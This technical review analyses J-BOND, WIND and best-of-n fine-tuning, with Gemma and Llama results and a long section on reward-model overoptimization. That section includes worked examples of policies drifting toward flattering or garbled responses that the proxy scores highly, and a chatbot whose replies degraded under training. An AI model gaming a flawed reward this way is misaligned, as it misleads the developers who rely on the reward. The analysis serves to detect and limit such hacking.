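Yang and colleagues call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" because every round needs multiple samples. Their alternative, WIND (win rate dominance), builds on their finding that repeated best-of-n converges to the equilibrium of a game whose payoff is the logarithm of a win probability. WIND uses the win probability itself as the payoff.

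With a KL penalty of weight c and a step size s, the exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \left[\pi_t(y)\cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{cs}\cdot e^{\,s\,w_t(y)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+cs}},$$

where w_t(y) is the probability that y beats a fresh response from the current policy, with ties counting as half. Responses that usually win become more likely, and the reference term limits how far the policy drifts. Yang and colleagues prove that the two games share a solution when c = 0, and that for small c their solutions differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially as c approaches zero.

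Removing the logarithm saves samples. WIND draws two responses to each prompt from the current policy, checks which one wins, and trains the network's raw score for one of them towards a target that is higher after a win than after a loss. A single comparison is a very noisy estimate of a win probability, but squared-error regression learns the average of its targets, so the noise cancels out over many examples. This wouldn't work with the logarithm, because a single loss would give a target of minus infinity.

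Yang and colleagues also give a bound on the number of samples WIND needs, which grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted KL between the trained policy and the ideal one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network can represent every update exactly. Errors in the judge's win probabilities add a term proportional to 1/c, where c is the strength of the KL penalty, so the guarantee weakens as the penalty gets smaller.

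WIND samples two responses per prompt, compared with three for J-BOND and 17 or more in the XSum tests. The objection about the amount of sampling therefore applies much more to iterative BOND with many quantile samples than to J-BOND.

### Testing WIND on Llama 3

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three methods: WIND, a variant of J-BOND, and SPPO. SPPO is an earlier method that trains a model on comparisons between its own responses. Each method ran for three iterations, with 20,000 prompts per iteration from the UltraFeedback dataset. The judge was PairRM, a model that compares responses in pairs.

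They evaluated the results on GSM8K, on HellaSwag (choosing sensible sentence endings), on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations. The table gives the scores after the first and third iterations:

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 75.82 → 77.18 | 78.73 → 79.31 | 65.77 → 65.87 | 7.99 → 8.20 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 → 76.12 | 77.70 → 77.36 | 65.73 → 65.83 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
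| SPPO | 75.44 → 74.91 | 79.80 → 80.86 | 65.65 → 65.60 | 8.03 → 7.91 |

WIND improved on all four benchmarks, and the J-BOND variant hardly changed. The variant was level on GSM8K and slightly up on MMLU, and its drop of 0.08 on MT-Bench is small enough to be noise, since the comparison has no repeated runs. SPPO gained a point on HellaSwag. Yang and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they describe both baselines, SPPO and the J-BOND variant, as getting worse with more iterations.

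It is unclear how far this applies to J-BOND itself, because Yang and colleagues don't specify how their variant differs from the published algorithm. They built all three methods on SPPO's code and say only that they changed the objectives and the sampling. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a sixth of what Sessa and colleagues used on Gemma, and compounding is slower when the policy changes slowly. If the variant replaced its anchor once per iteration, three perfect iterations would give an effective n of only 8.

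Yang and colleagues also compared running times and reported that WIND was much more sample-efficient during data generation. Generating two responses instead of the three in J-BOND as published would reduce the number of responses generated by a third. Any larger saving would have to come from how they implemented the variant.

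## When compounding passes the peak of true reward

Each J-BOND round takes little compute, so it is easy to run too many. Because the algorithm has no fixed target, the proxy reward can keep rising long after the true reward has started to fall. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of how many rounds they can run against a reward model before the true reward starts to fall.

### The four responses with true rewards

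The earlier example had four possible responses, A, B, C and D, in rising order of proxy reward. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −1. The reward model then ranks A, B and C correctly but puts D, the worst response, at the top. D might be a thank-you note so full of flattery that it sounds insincere. With perfect rounds, the policy develops as follows:

| Round | Effective n | Win rate against the reference, by proxy | Expected true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
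|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 74% |
| 1 | 2 | 65% | 0.78 | 58% |
| 2 | 4 | 78% | 0.70 | 32% |
| 3 | 8 | 87% | 0.23 | 8% |
| 4 | 16 | 92% | −0.45 | under 1% |

The true reward peaks after one round, which mostly replaces A with better responses. By round 3 it is well below its starting value, although the proxy win rate is still rising.

The last column covers pairs of different responses drawn from the current policy. The reward model never changes. It ranks 74% of pairs correctly on the reference policy's responses, which would be a respectable validation score. Its only mistake is about a response that the reference policy writes 10% of the time, but selection makes that response common. Testing the reward model only on the reference policy's responses would miss this problem.

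Accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee a higher true reward either. After round 1, the reward model still ranks 58% of pairs correctly, yet the next round lowers the true reward because choosing D over C loses 3 points, while correctly choosing C over B gains only 1.

### A law for best-of-n

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward rises and falls in language models. Human labels for a full curve would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n on a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, using the proxy to choose each winner and the gold model to score it.

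If d is the square root of the KL from the reference, the gain in true reward followed the formula

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The coefficient a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well.

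Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count, and b was smaller for larger proxies. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

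$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every proxy gain is real. Such noise lowers a, but it can't make the true reward fall. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a reward model that learned to favour longer answers from data in which they really were better, and keeps favouring length beyond that range. Gao and colleagues think that this kind of error mostly accounts for b.

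The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and gold scores on single prompts are more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, despite a much higher proxy score. At n = 30,000, the best answer described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge.

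Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is clearly an imperfect measure of human preference too. Gao and colleagues warn that their set-up gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

### Converting the peak into rounds

The slope of the law is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad G = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

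The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the d at the peak and therefore four times the KL, for any a and b.

Suppose the peak is at 4 nats. By the best-of-n formula, this corresponds to n ≈ 147, or about 7 perfect rounds. The gain is gone at 16 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 24 million, or about 25 rounds. The table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, which put the peak at 4 nats and make the largest gain one standard deviation of the gold score:

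| Perfect rounds | KL from the reference (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 3.86 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.93 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 9.40 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 12.86 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 16.33 | −0.04 |

The peak is broad enough that a developer doesn't need to find the exact best round. Stopping anywhere between rounds 5 and 10 keeps at least 95% of the possible gain, but running to round 20 would lose most of it.

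Getting that far with ordinary sampling would be impractical, because a single answer would take 24 million generations. With batches of 128 prompts, J-BOND could complete 25 rounds of 50 steps using 480,000 generations in total. In the idealised model with η = 0.02, the policy passes the peak after about 220 steps and loses the whole gain after about 820. If the policy closes only 2% of the gap to its target per step, these figures become roughly 580 and 2,000.

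The figure of 25 rounds extrapolates the law well beyond its data, which end at n = 60,000, or just under 16 rounds. The formula must also fail eventually, because it predicts that true reward falls without limit, whereas endless repetition leads to the responses with the highest proxy reward, whose true reward is finite.

### Whether the law applies to a trained policy

If every round were perfect, the law would apply to J-BOND directly, because the policy would have the same distribution as best-of-n. Real training is less exact. For the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, Gao and colleagues found a different formula:

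$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

Here the gain falls to zero when the KL is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. A policy whose true reward peaked at 4 nats would lose all of its gain at about 30 nats instead of 16.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when true reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. The proxy win rate is therefore probably a better guide than KL to the number of rounds in a real J-BOND run, because KL includes changes unrelated to reward.

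*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the evidence to DPO and similar methods. It uses GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true reward. The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, had a similar error. The rise and fall therefore appears under several training methods, but the data don't determine how fast the late decline is.

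Sessa and colleagues plot proxy reward and KL for their J-BOND runs but no separate measure of true reward, so we can't tell from these plots whether any of the Gemma runs passed the peak of true reward. MT-Bench scores drop for Yang and colleagues' J-BOND variant, but the drop is too small to show whether true reward had peaked.

### Does ranking protect against reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their reward resists hacking because it depends only on a response's rank and because the logarithm makes it mainly penalize bad responses. Both properties help, but repeated rounds weaken the protection.

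Suppose a fault in the reward model gives one garbled note a score of 50, while ordinary notes score between −3 and 3. The reference policy produces the garbled note once in a million draws. Under standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score. For the garbled note that factor is e⁵⁰, so the policy would produce almost nothing else.

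Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, however high its score. Like the one-in-a-million response discussed earlier, the garbled note would still be rare after ten perfect rounds but would dominate after twenty. Ranking therefore gives the developer time to notice the fault but doesn't correct it.

The logarithm's protection fades in a similar way. A response at the reference's 99th percentile has a log quantile of −0.01, so at first there is hardly any pressure to replace it with something more extreme. Under an anchor with effective n, the same response's log quantile is n times as large. It reaches −1.29 after seven perfect rounds and doubles with each further round. The moving anchor therefore keeps restoring the pressure towards the top of the ranking, where the reward model may be wrong.

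Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this problem for best-of-n sampling. Let T(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the proxy ranking. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 T(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

V(n) can fall as n grows only if T(u) turns down somewhere, as it does for response D.

Whether the true reward eventually declines depends on the reward model's largest errors. If the errors are independent of the true reward and follow a bell curve, more selection always raises the true reward. If very large errors are more common than that, an extreme score is probably due to an error, and the true reward eventually returns to the reference's average. It can fall below that average if the errors vary most for bad responses. In one simulation where the true reward declined, the reward model still ranked about 83%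 of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models. In one experiment, a model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and a reward model called Tulu scored them. When Tulu received both the question and the answer, correctness peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. Masking the question while keeping its place in the input removed the clear decline. The decline therefore seems to come more from the unusual input format than from the missing information.

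In a wider test with public data from five tasks, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all involved writing code. This is reassuring for light selection, but each prompt had only 32 responses, enough to test the equivalent of five perfect rounds. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until n approaches 1,000, or about round 10.

### How many rounds the preference data can support

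A better reward model should allow more rounds, and a developer can improve it by collecting more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how the safe amount of optimization grows with the number of comparisons L. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2hL)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and h is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. The second term arises because comparisons carry information only about the responses they include. Among m independent draws from a bell curve, even the best is only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean.

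They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Later rounds of best-of-2 add about ln 2 nats each, so doubling the comparisons supports about one more round, or half a round under their more cautious lower bound. Because h is unknown in practice, the rule can be used to choose how many rounds to add when the data grow, but not how many to run initially.

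Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the slow growth. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tried n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the square root of ln L explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. Plain ln L did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiments selected and reweighted existing responses without training a policy, so the rule has yet to be tested on J-BOND.

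### Selecting with a reward and training on it

A reward model that works well for choosing among a few answers may still be unsafe as a training target. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* reports such a case for a mental-health support chatbot. The reward combined predictions of many user behaviours, such as gaining an insight or ending the conversation. In simulated conversations, choosing the highest-reward answer out of n raised the predicted share of returning users by 1.0 percentage point at n = 2 and 3.7 points at n = 64.

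The researchers then trained a policy on the same reward with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Its messages grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Simulated users agreed less, gained fewer insights and disengaged more, the opposite of what the training was meant to produce. The researchers suggest that offline distillation is safer because it can only reweight behaviours that the starting model already shows. But with one loss function, the distilled policy's replies collapsed into a repeated filler word while its predicted retention stayed high.

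J-BOND falls between these methods. Its imitation term only reweights the anchor's behaviour, but the anchor moves, so responses the reference policy almost never produced can become common over many rounds. Its policy-gradient term trains on the policy's own responses, as GRPO does. The chatbot experiments had no moving anchor, so they suggest only by analogy that J-BOND could have the same problem.

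Selection made simulated users agree more often, but distillation reversed this in several of the trained policies. True-reward measurements on best-of-n samples may therefore poorly predict the true reward of a policy distilled from them, which is a reason to test the trained policy itself.

### Deciding when to stop

J-BOND's pairs of anchor responses already provide most of what a stopping test needs. A random draw from the anchor is equally likely to be the winner or the loser of its pair, while best-of-2 always returns the winner. If t is the true reward, one more perfect round therefore changes its expected value by

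$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[t(y_{\text{win}}) - t(y_{\text{lose}})\right].$$

In the four-response example, this is +0.18 at the start and −0.08 after round 1, so the test correctly indicates stopping after one round. In practice, people or a stronger judge would score a sample of these pairs on prompts held out from training. The judge should differ from the proxy as much as possible, because a similar reward model may make the same mistakes.

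The test needs many labels near the peak, where each round changes true reward only slightly. With the invented coefficients above, round 10 lowers it by 0.03 standard deviations. If true reward has a standard deviation of 1 within each policy, detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 2,800 pairs. Comparing the round-15 policy with a saved copy from round 7 takes only about 100 pairs, because the difference is ten times as large. A developer should therefore keep earlier checkpoints and compare the current policy with one from several rounds before.

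*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for estimating the best n for sampling. It uses responses with both proxy and true scores to find the *hacking threshold*, the point after which true reward declines. A developer could run HedgeTune on reference samples before training, then stop J-BOND at about the same effective n.

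The number of responses sampled per prompt limits such a forecast. Gui and colleagues advise against extending a rising curve beyond that number, since a rare flaw among the top responses may not have appeared yet. With 256 reference responses, the limit is eight perfect rounds. Samples from the current policy are less limited in this way because, after eight rounds of improvement, the policy regularly writes responses the reference would rarely produce.

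It is also risky to assume that the first decline is permanent, because the true reward can rise again. Theorem 1 of Khalaf and colleagues is too strong in stating that, for best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom 50% of the proxy ranking, 1 for the next 40%, 0 for the next 9.9% and 1 for the top 0.1%. Under perfect rounds, the expected true reward is 0.60 after two rounds, 0.06 after six and 0.64 after ten.

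The corresponding theorem of Gui and colleagues avoids this problem by showing that V(n) can't have more turns than T(u), so a single peak is guaranteed only if T(u) has at most one turn. Stopping at the first clear decline is still sensible for most runs, because a later recovery is speculative and the policy would get worse in the meantime.

### Slowing down and pulling back

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND with a slower anchor and a stronger KL penalty, but measured only the effects on proxy reward and KL. In the ideal model, slowing the anchor by lowering η doesn't move the peak, because every run passes through the same sequence of policies, but it gives the developer more time and more checkpoints near the peak. If a slower anchor also reduces noise, it might improve true reward at a given KL, but testing this would require a separate judge.

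At larger γ, J-BOND gets more proxy reward at a given KL, but this may not bring more true reward. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, proxy reward at a given KL also rose, but true reward didn't measurably improve. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier.

Some evidence favours J-BOND, however. The penalty that Gao and colleagues tested pulled the policy towards its initial version, whereas J-BOND's pulls it towards a recent one. PPO's built-in restraint also limits change relative to a recent policy, and it seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

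A permanent pull towards the original reference could stop the compounding, but its strength would be hard to set. With Yang and colleagues' reference penalty, effective n settles at c/(c−1) for a weight c, which is 101 when c is 1.01 and 201 when c is 1.005. An n of about 147 would require setting c to within a fraction of a percent, so this penalty works better for keeping n very small.

Moving the weights back toward the reference after training, with WARP's usual setting, would undo fewer than two rounds if it worked like a geometric average. An arithmetic average of the trained policy and the reference has a larger effect, but it can still miss the peak of true reward. In the four-response example, combining 30% of the round-4 policy with 70% of the reference gives an expected true reward of 0.29. Restoring the saved round-1 checkpoint is simpler and gives 0.78.

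Another option is to smooth the selection. Aminian and colleagues bound how far smoothed best-of-n falls short of the best achievable true reward, and identify cases where it does better than always choosing the top score. Their analysis covers a single selection, but the effects of smoothed selection also compound over repeated rounds. If J-BOND imitated the better anchor response only 75% of the time, a rare top-ranked response could still become 1.5 times as likely in each round. It could eventually take over, though it would need about 1.7 times as many rounds to reach the same share.

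### Refreshing the reward model

The remedies above leave the reward model's mistakes in place. A developer can instead collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues use their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If v successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the gain becomes

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln v).$$

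Refreshing therefore adds b·d·ln v. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, refreshing reduces the errors that appear when responses become extreme, but not the losses from ordinary noise in the scores.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances d add up across iterations. The second assumption fits J-BOND poorly. On Gemma 7B, the KL grew linearly with training, so d, its square root, grew more and more slowly. The formula is a good reason to try refreshing the reward model, but not a sound basis for predicting how much J-BOND would gain.

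The developer should refresh the reward model before the policy has lost most of its variety, because a new reward model can favour only responses that the policy still writes. Suppose new comparisons in the four-response example show that D is the worst response, and the new reward model ranks all four correctly. If the developer switches to it after round 2, two more perfect rounds raise the expected true reward from 0.70 to 1.85. If the developer switches after round 5, C has only 3% of the probability left, and two more rounds raise the expected true reward only from −0.90 to −0.61.

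## Results and reported use on Gemma models

J-BOND's proxy reward can keep rising for as long as training continues, so we need other measurements to judge the method. Sessa and colleagues published several for Gemma 7B and compared J-BOND with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Google DeepMind has also used J-BOND on models that anyone can download, but it has disclosed little about those training runs.

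### The comparison with REINFORCE

The standard algorithm was REINFORCE, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - w\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r(y) is the reward model's raw score and w is the weight on KL from the fixed reference policy. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and each one's return serves as the baseline for the other. If two thank-you notes score 1.2 and 2.4, and we ignore the KL term, REINFORCE gives the first a weight of −1.2 and the second a weight of +1.2.

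The weight w is hard to choose because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/w). If one note scores a point higher than another, its probability is therefore multiplied by 2.7 times as much at w = 1 and about 22,000 times as much at w = 0.1. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, w would have to be ten times as large to give the same policy. J-BOND avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

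Sessa and colleagues ran REINFORCE with weights w = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and J-BOND with η = 0.02. With REINFORCE, larger weights led to lower reward and lower KL. J-BOND's reward kept improving while its KL rose linearly, and it had a better trade-off between reward and KL than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

This is a practical advantage, because one J-BOND run covers a range of distances from the reference that would take several REINFORCE runs. But the stopping point now largely determines that distance, as w did for REINFORCE, and J-BOND has its own settings. Sessa and colleagues give η for this comparison but not γ.

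The comparison also doesn't isolate the source of J-BOND's advantage, because J-BOND used a moving anchor and REINFORCE used a fixed reference. Ramé and colleagues found with WARP that an EMA anchor improves the trade-off in ordinary reinforcement learning too, so some of J-BOND's lead may come from the anchor rather than from best-of-2. Running REINFORCE with the same EMA anchor would have tested this.

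### Scores on other tests

Sessa and colleagues also compared the trained policies on four benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompts: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), and Big Bench Hard, or BBH (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks).

For a broader measure of quality, Google's Gemini model compared the policies' answers with those of three Mistral models on prompts held out from training. It scored each comparison from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better) in steps of 0.5.

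| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.6 | 31.2 | +4.6 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 | +8.8 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28.0 | +1.2 |
| BBH | 53.3 | 54.1 | +0.8 |
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.02 |
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.01 |
| Gemini's score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

Sessa and colleagues conclude that J-BOND is consistently and significantly better. It scores higher on all seven measures, but most of the gaps are small and the paper gives no error margins. The gap on GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 problems is about 4.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. The same rough calculation gives 1.5 standard errors for GPQA's main set of 448 questions, 1.3 for the 5,000 problems of MATH and 0.9 for BBH. This calculation treats the two policies' answers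 as independent, so a question-by-question comparison would probably be more sensitive.

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. REINFORCE scored barely above chance, and J-BOND was not far above chance either. In Gemini's comparisons, a gain of 0.01 to 0.03 is equivalent to moving the verdict up one step on 2% to 6% of prompts. The seven results aren't independent, because one lucky training run could improve several of them at once.

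The table has no row for the reference policy, so we can't tell whether J-BOND made Gemma better at mathematics or REINFORCE made it worse. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024) reports a GSM8K score of 46.4 for the pretrained 7B model, close to the REINFORCE result. That model had not yet had supervised fine-tuning, and the test conditions may have differed, so this is only weak evidence that J-BOND improved the model. A gain of almost nine points on school mathematics is a little surprising, because the training prompts were conversational.

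All of these scores come from a 2024 model. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) reports 75.6 on MATH for a model with only 4 billion parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) reports 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, for a 31-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE might be larger or smaller on newer models like these.

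### What choosing the best checkpoint hides

Sessa and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints from each method and reported the best results. The choice of checkpoint matters especially for J-BOND, because its training has no natural stopping point.

The published scores show that J-BOND can reach a good policy at some point in training, but not how long the policy stays good or whether the last checkpoint is usable. For example, a run whose GSM8K score climbs to 54 and stays there would produce the same table entry as one that reaches 54 and then drops to 40 as training continues. Plotting the benchmark scores against training steps would have helped answer these questions, and might also have shown roughly where true reward peaked.

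Picking the best checkpoint also inflates the score. If ten equally good checkpoints had GSM8K scores with independent errors of 1.4 points, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, since checkpoints tested on the same questions tend to have correlated errors.

Both methods benefit from this selection, so it doesn't necessarily favour J-BOND. If the candidates for the baseline came from all four REINFORCE runs, REINFORCE may have had more checkpoints to choose from. But Sessa and colleagues don't report how many checkpoints they tried, or whether a single checkpoint produced all the scores in a column. If different checkpoints did, there may be no single policy that achieved all of them. It would be a cleaner test to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another.

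### The released models of 2024

In the July 2024 version of their paper, Sessa and colleagues state that J-BOND was used to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B) and CodeGemma 1.1. They introduce the list with "such as", so it may be incomplete, and we can't tell from it whether J-BOND also trained Gemma 2. The 2025 conference version omits the paragraph containing this list.

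Google's own reports on these models are vaguer. *Gemma* (Gemma Team) mentions only "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm", and *RecurrentGemma* (Botev, De and colleagues, 2024) refers to "a novel RLHF algorithm" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Both descriptions fit a method that Google had not yet published. All six people credited with RLHF on RecurrentGemma are also authors of the BOND paper, so that paper's later statement is first-hand.

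CodeGemma 1.1, released in May 2024, updated a pretrained 2B model and an instruction-tuned 7B model (CodeGemma Team, 2024). J-BOND was presumably used only on the 7B model, because the 2B model is a code-completion model without instruction tuning.

For Gemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma, human raters compared the final models with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. They used about 1,000 prompts for instruction following and about 400 for basic safety. The win rates count ties as half a win:

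| Model | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 45.0% | 60.1% |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 43.7% | 59.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 points for instruction following and ±3 points for safety. The larger models clearly beat Mistral 7B on both measures. The 2B models lost to it on instruction following, though it is more than twice their size.

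These results are the best evidence that a J-BOND run can produce a useful policy, because people judged the finished models. They also suggest that the method works with more than one architecture, since RecurrentGemma replaces much of the usual attention with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text so far.

However, the win rates don't show that J-BOND was better than the alternatives. Mistral 7B also had different pretraining, fine-tuning data and developers, and any of these could explain the result. To test this, Google would have had to train the same Gemma model with another algorithm and show both versions to the raters.

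*RecurrentGemma* also reports mixed scores from before and after instruction tuning. The 9B model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 38.6 to 47.7. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, its score fell from 95.9 to 67.1. Instruction tuning included both supervised fine-tuning and J-BOND, so either stage could have caused these changes.

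### Gemma 3 and its "improved versions of BOND"

The Gemma Team reports in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) that the models were distilled from a larger instruction-tuned teacher, then trained with reinforcement learning based on "improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP. WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages the weights of several reward models into one, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any single model. WARP similarly merges the weights of several policies.

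The Gemma 3 report describes a change in the rewards but doesn't explain the improvements to BOND. The rewards came from averaged reward models trained on human feedback, but also from running code and checking mathematical answers against known solutions.

Rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong would suit the published J-BOND algorithm badly if used alone, because many responses would tie. The policy receives the penalty only when its answer is wrong and both anchor answers are right. If the anchor solves a problem 10% of the time, both of its answers are right only 1% of the time, so the policy almost never receives the penalty.

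The idealised calculation below uses the same assumptions as the earlier one for graded rewards, with the anchor fixed and the backward term trained to convergence. Ties are broken at random.

| Anchor's success rate | After exact best-of-2 | After training on J-BOND's two-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 75% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 98.8% |

J-BOND's reward works well on problems the policy already usually solves, but it provides hardly any training signal on difficult ones. The imitation term would help, since its target is exact best-of-2. But at a success rate of 10%, both anchor answers are wrong 81% of the time, and the policy would then learn to imitate a wrong answer.

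Part of the shortfall comes from leaving out the correction factor in Theorem 1 of Sessa and colleagues, which has a large effect when most responses tie. A developer could restore the factor, draw more anchor samples, or add a graded reward to break the ties. The Gemma Team may have done one of these or something else.

Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 on MATH, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 2 27B. Its preliminary rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, was 1338, compared with 1220 for the older model. But Google had also changed the architecture, the pretraining data and the rewards. The ablations in the Gemma 3 report cover attention layers, long contexts, teacher size and image processing, but not the reinforcement learning method, so the share of the gains that came from BOND is unknown.

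### Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, from July 2026, doesn't name BOND, WARM or WARP. The Gemma Team writes that post-training was similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Sessa and several other BOND authors are among the core contributors.

Some descendant of BOND could therefore plausibly have trained Gemma 4, but the report is not evidence that it did, because "similar" could describe a different algorithm. The thinking mode is also a reason to change the method, since it makes responses longer, and Zhang and Ba found problems with whole-response KL penalties on long responses.

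### What Google has not disclosed

The evidence for Google's use of BOND varies by model:

| Models | What Google's researchers have published |
|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma, CodeGemma 1.1 | J-BOND named as the algorithm, in the July 2024 BOND paper |
| Gemma 3 | "Improved versions of BOND" named, changes not described |
| Gemma 4 | Post-training described as similar to Gemma 3's, BOND not named |

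Neither the BOND paper nor the Gemma reports give the anchor's mixing rate, the number of training steps or the final KL from the reference for the released models. We can't infer these values from the published experiments, because small differences in settings compound. Sessa and colleagues tried mixing rates of η = 0.01 and η = 0.05 on Gemma 2B. In the ideal model, 500 steps would bring the anchor to an effective n of about 145 at the lower rate and about 39 billion at the higher one. Effective n grows much more slowly in real training, but the size of this range shows that we can't determine how strongly Google selected for reward just from knowing that it used J-BOND.

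The stopping rule is also undisclosed. The closest thing to one is in *Gemma*, which describes using a more capable model as an automatic rater to tune the settings and reduce reward hacking. The rater compared the policy's answers with those of baseline models, and human raters then assessed the final release candidates. Using the automatic rater is sensible because it is separate from the reward model the policy was optimizing. If the number of training steps was among the tuned settings, the rater's comparisons in effect determined when training stopped, but the report doesn't specify whether it was.

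Outsiders can't easily work out the missing numbers from the released weights. Both estimates of effective n described earlier need the reference policy, and one also needs the training reward model. For RecurrentGemma, Google released the pretrained and final models, but not the supervised fine-tuned model in between. Comparing the final model with the pretrained one would mix the effects of J-BOND with those of supervised fine-tuning.

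Testing the algorithm separately is easier because the paper gives the pseudocode and most of the settings. The Llama 3 experiments by Yang and colleagues aren't a conclusive test, because their J-BOND variant may differ from the original. A more informative replication would start from an open supervised fine-tuned model and an open reward model, correct the sign error in the pseudocode, and publish each checkpoint's effective n alongside human ratings.
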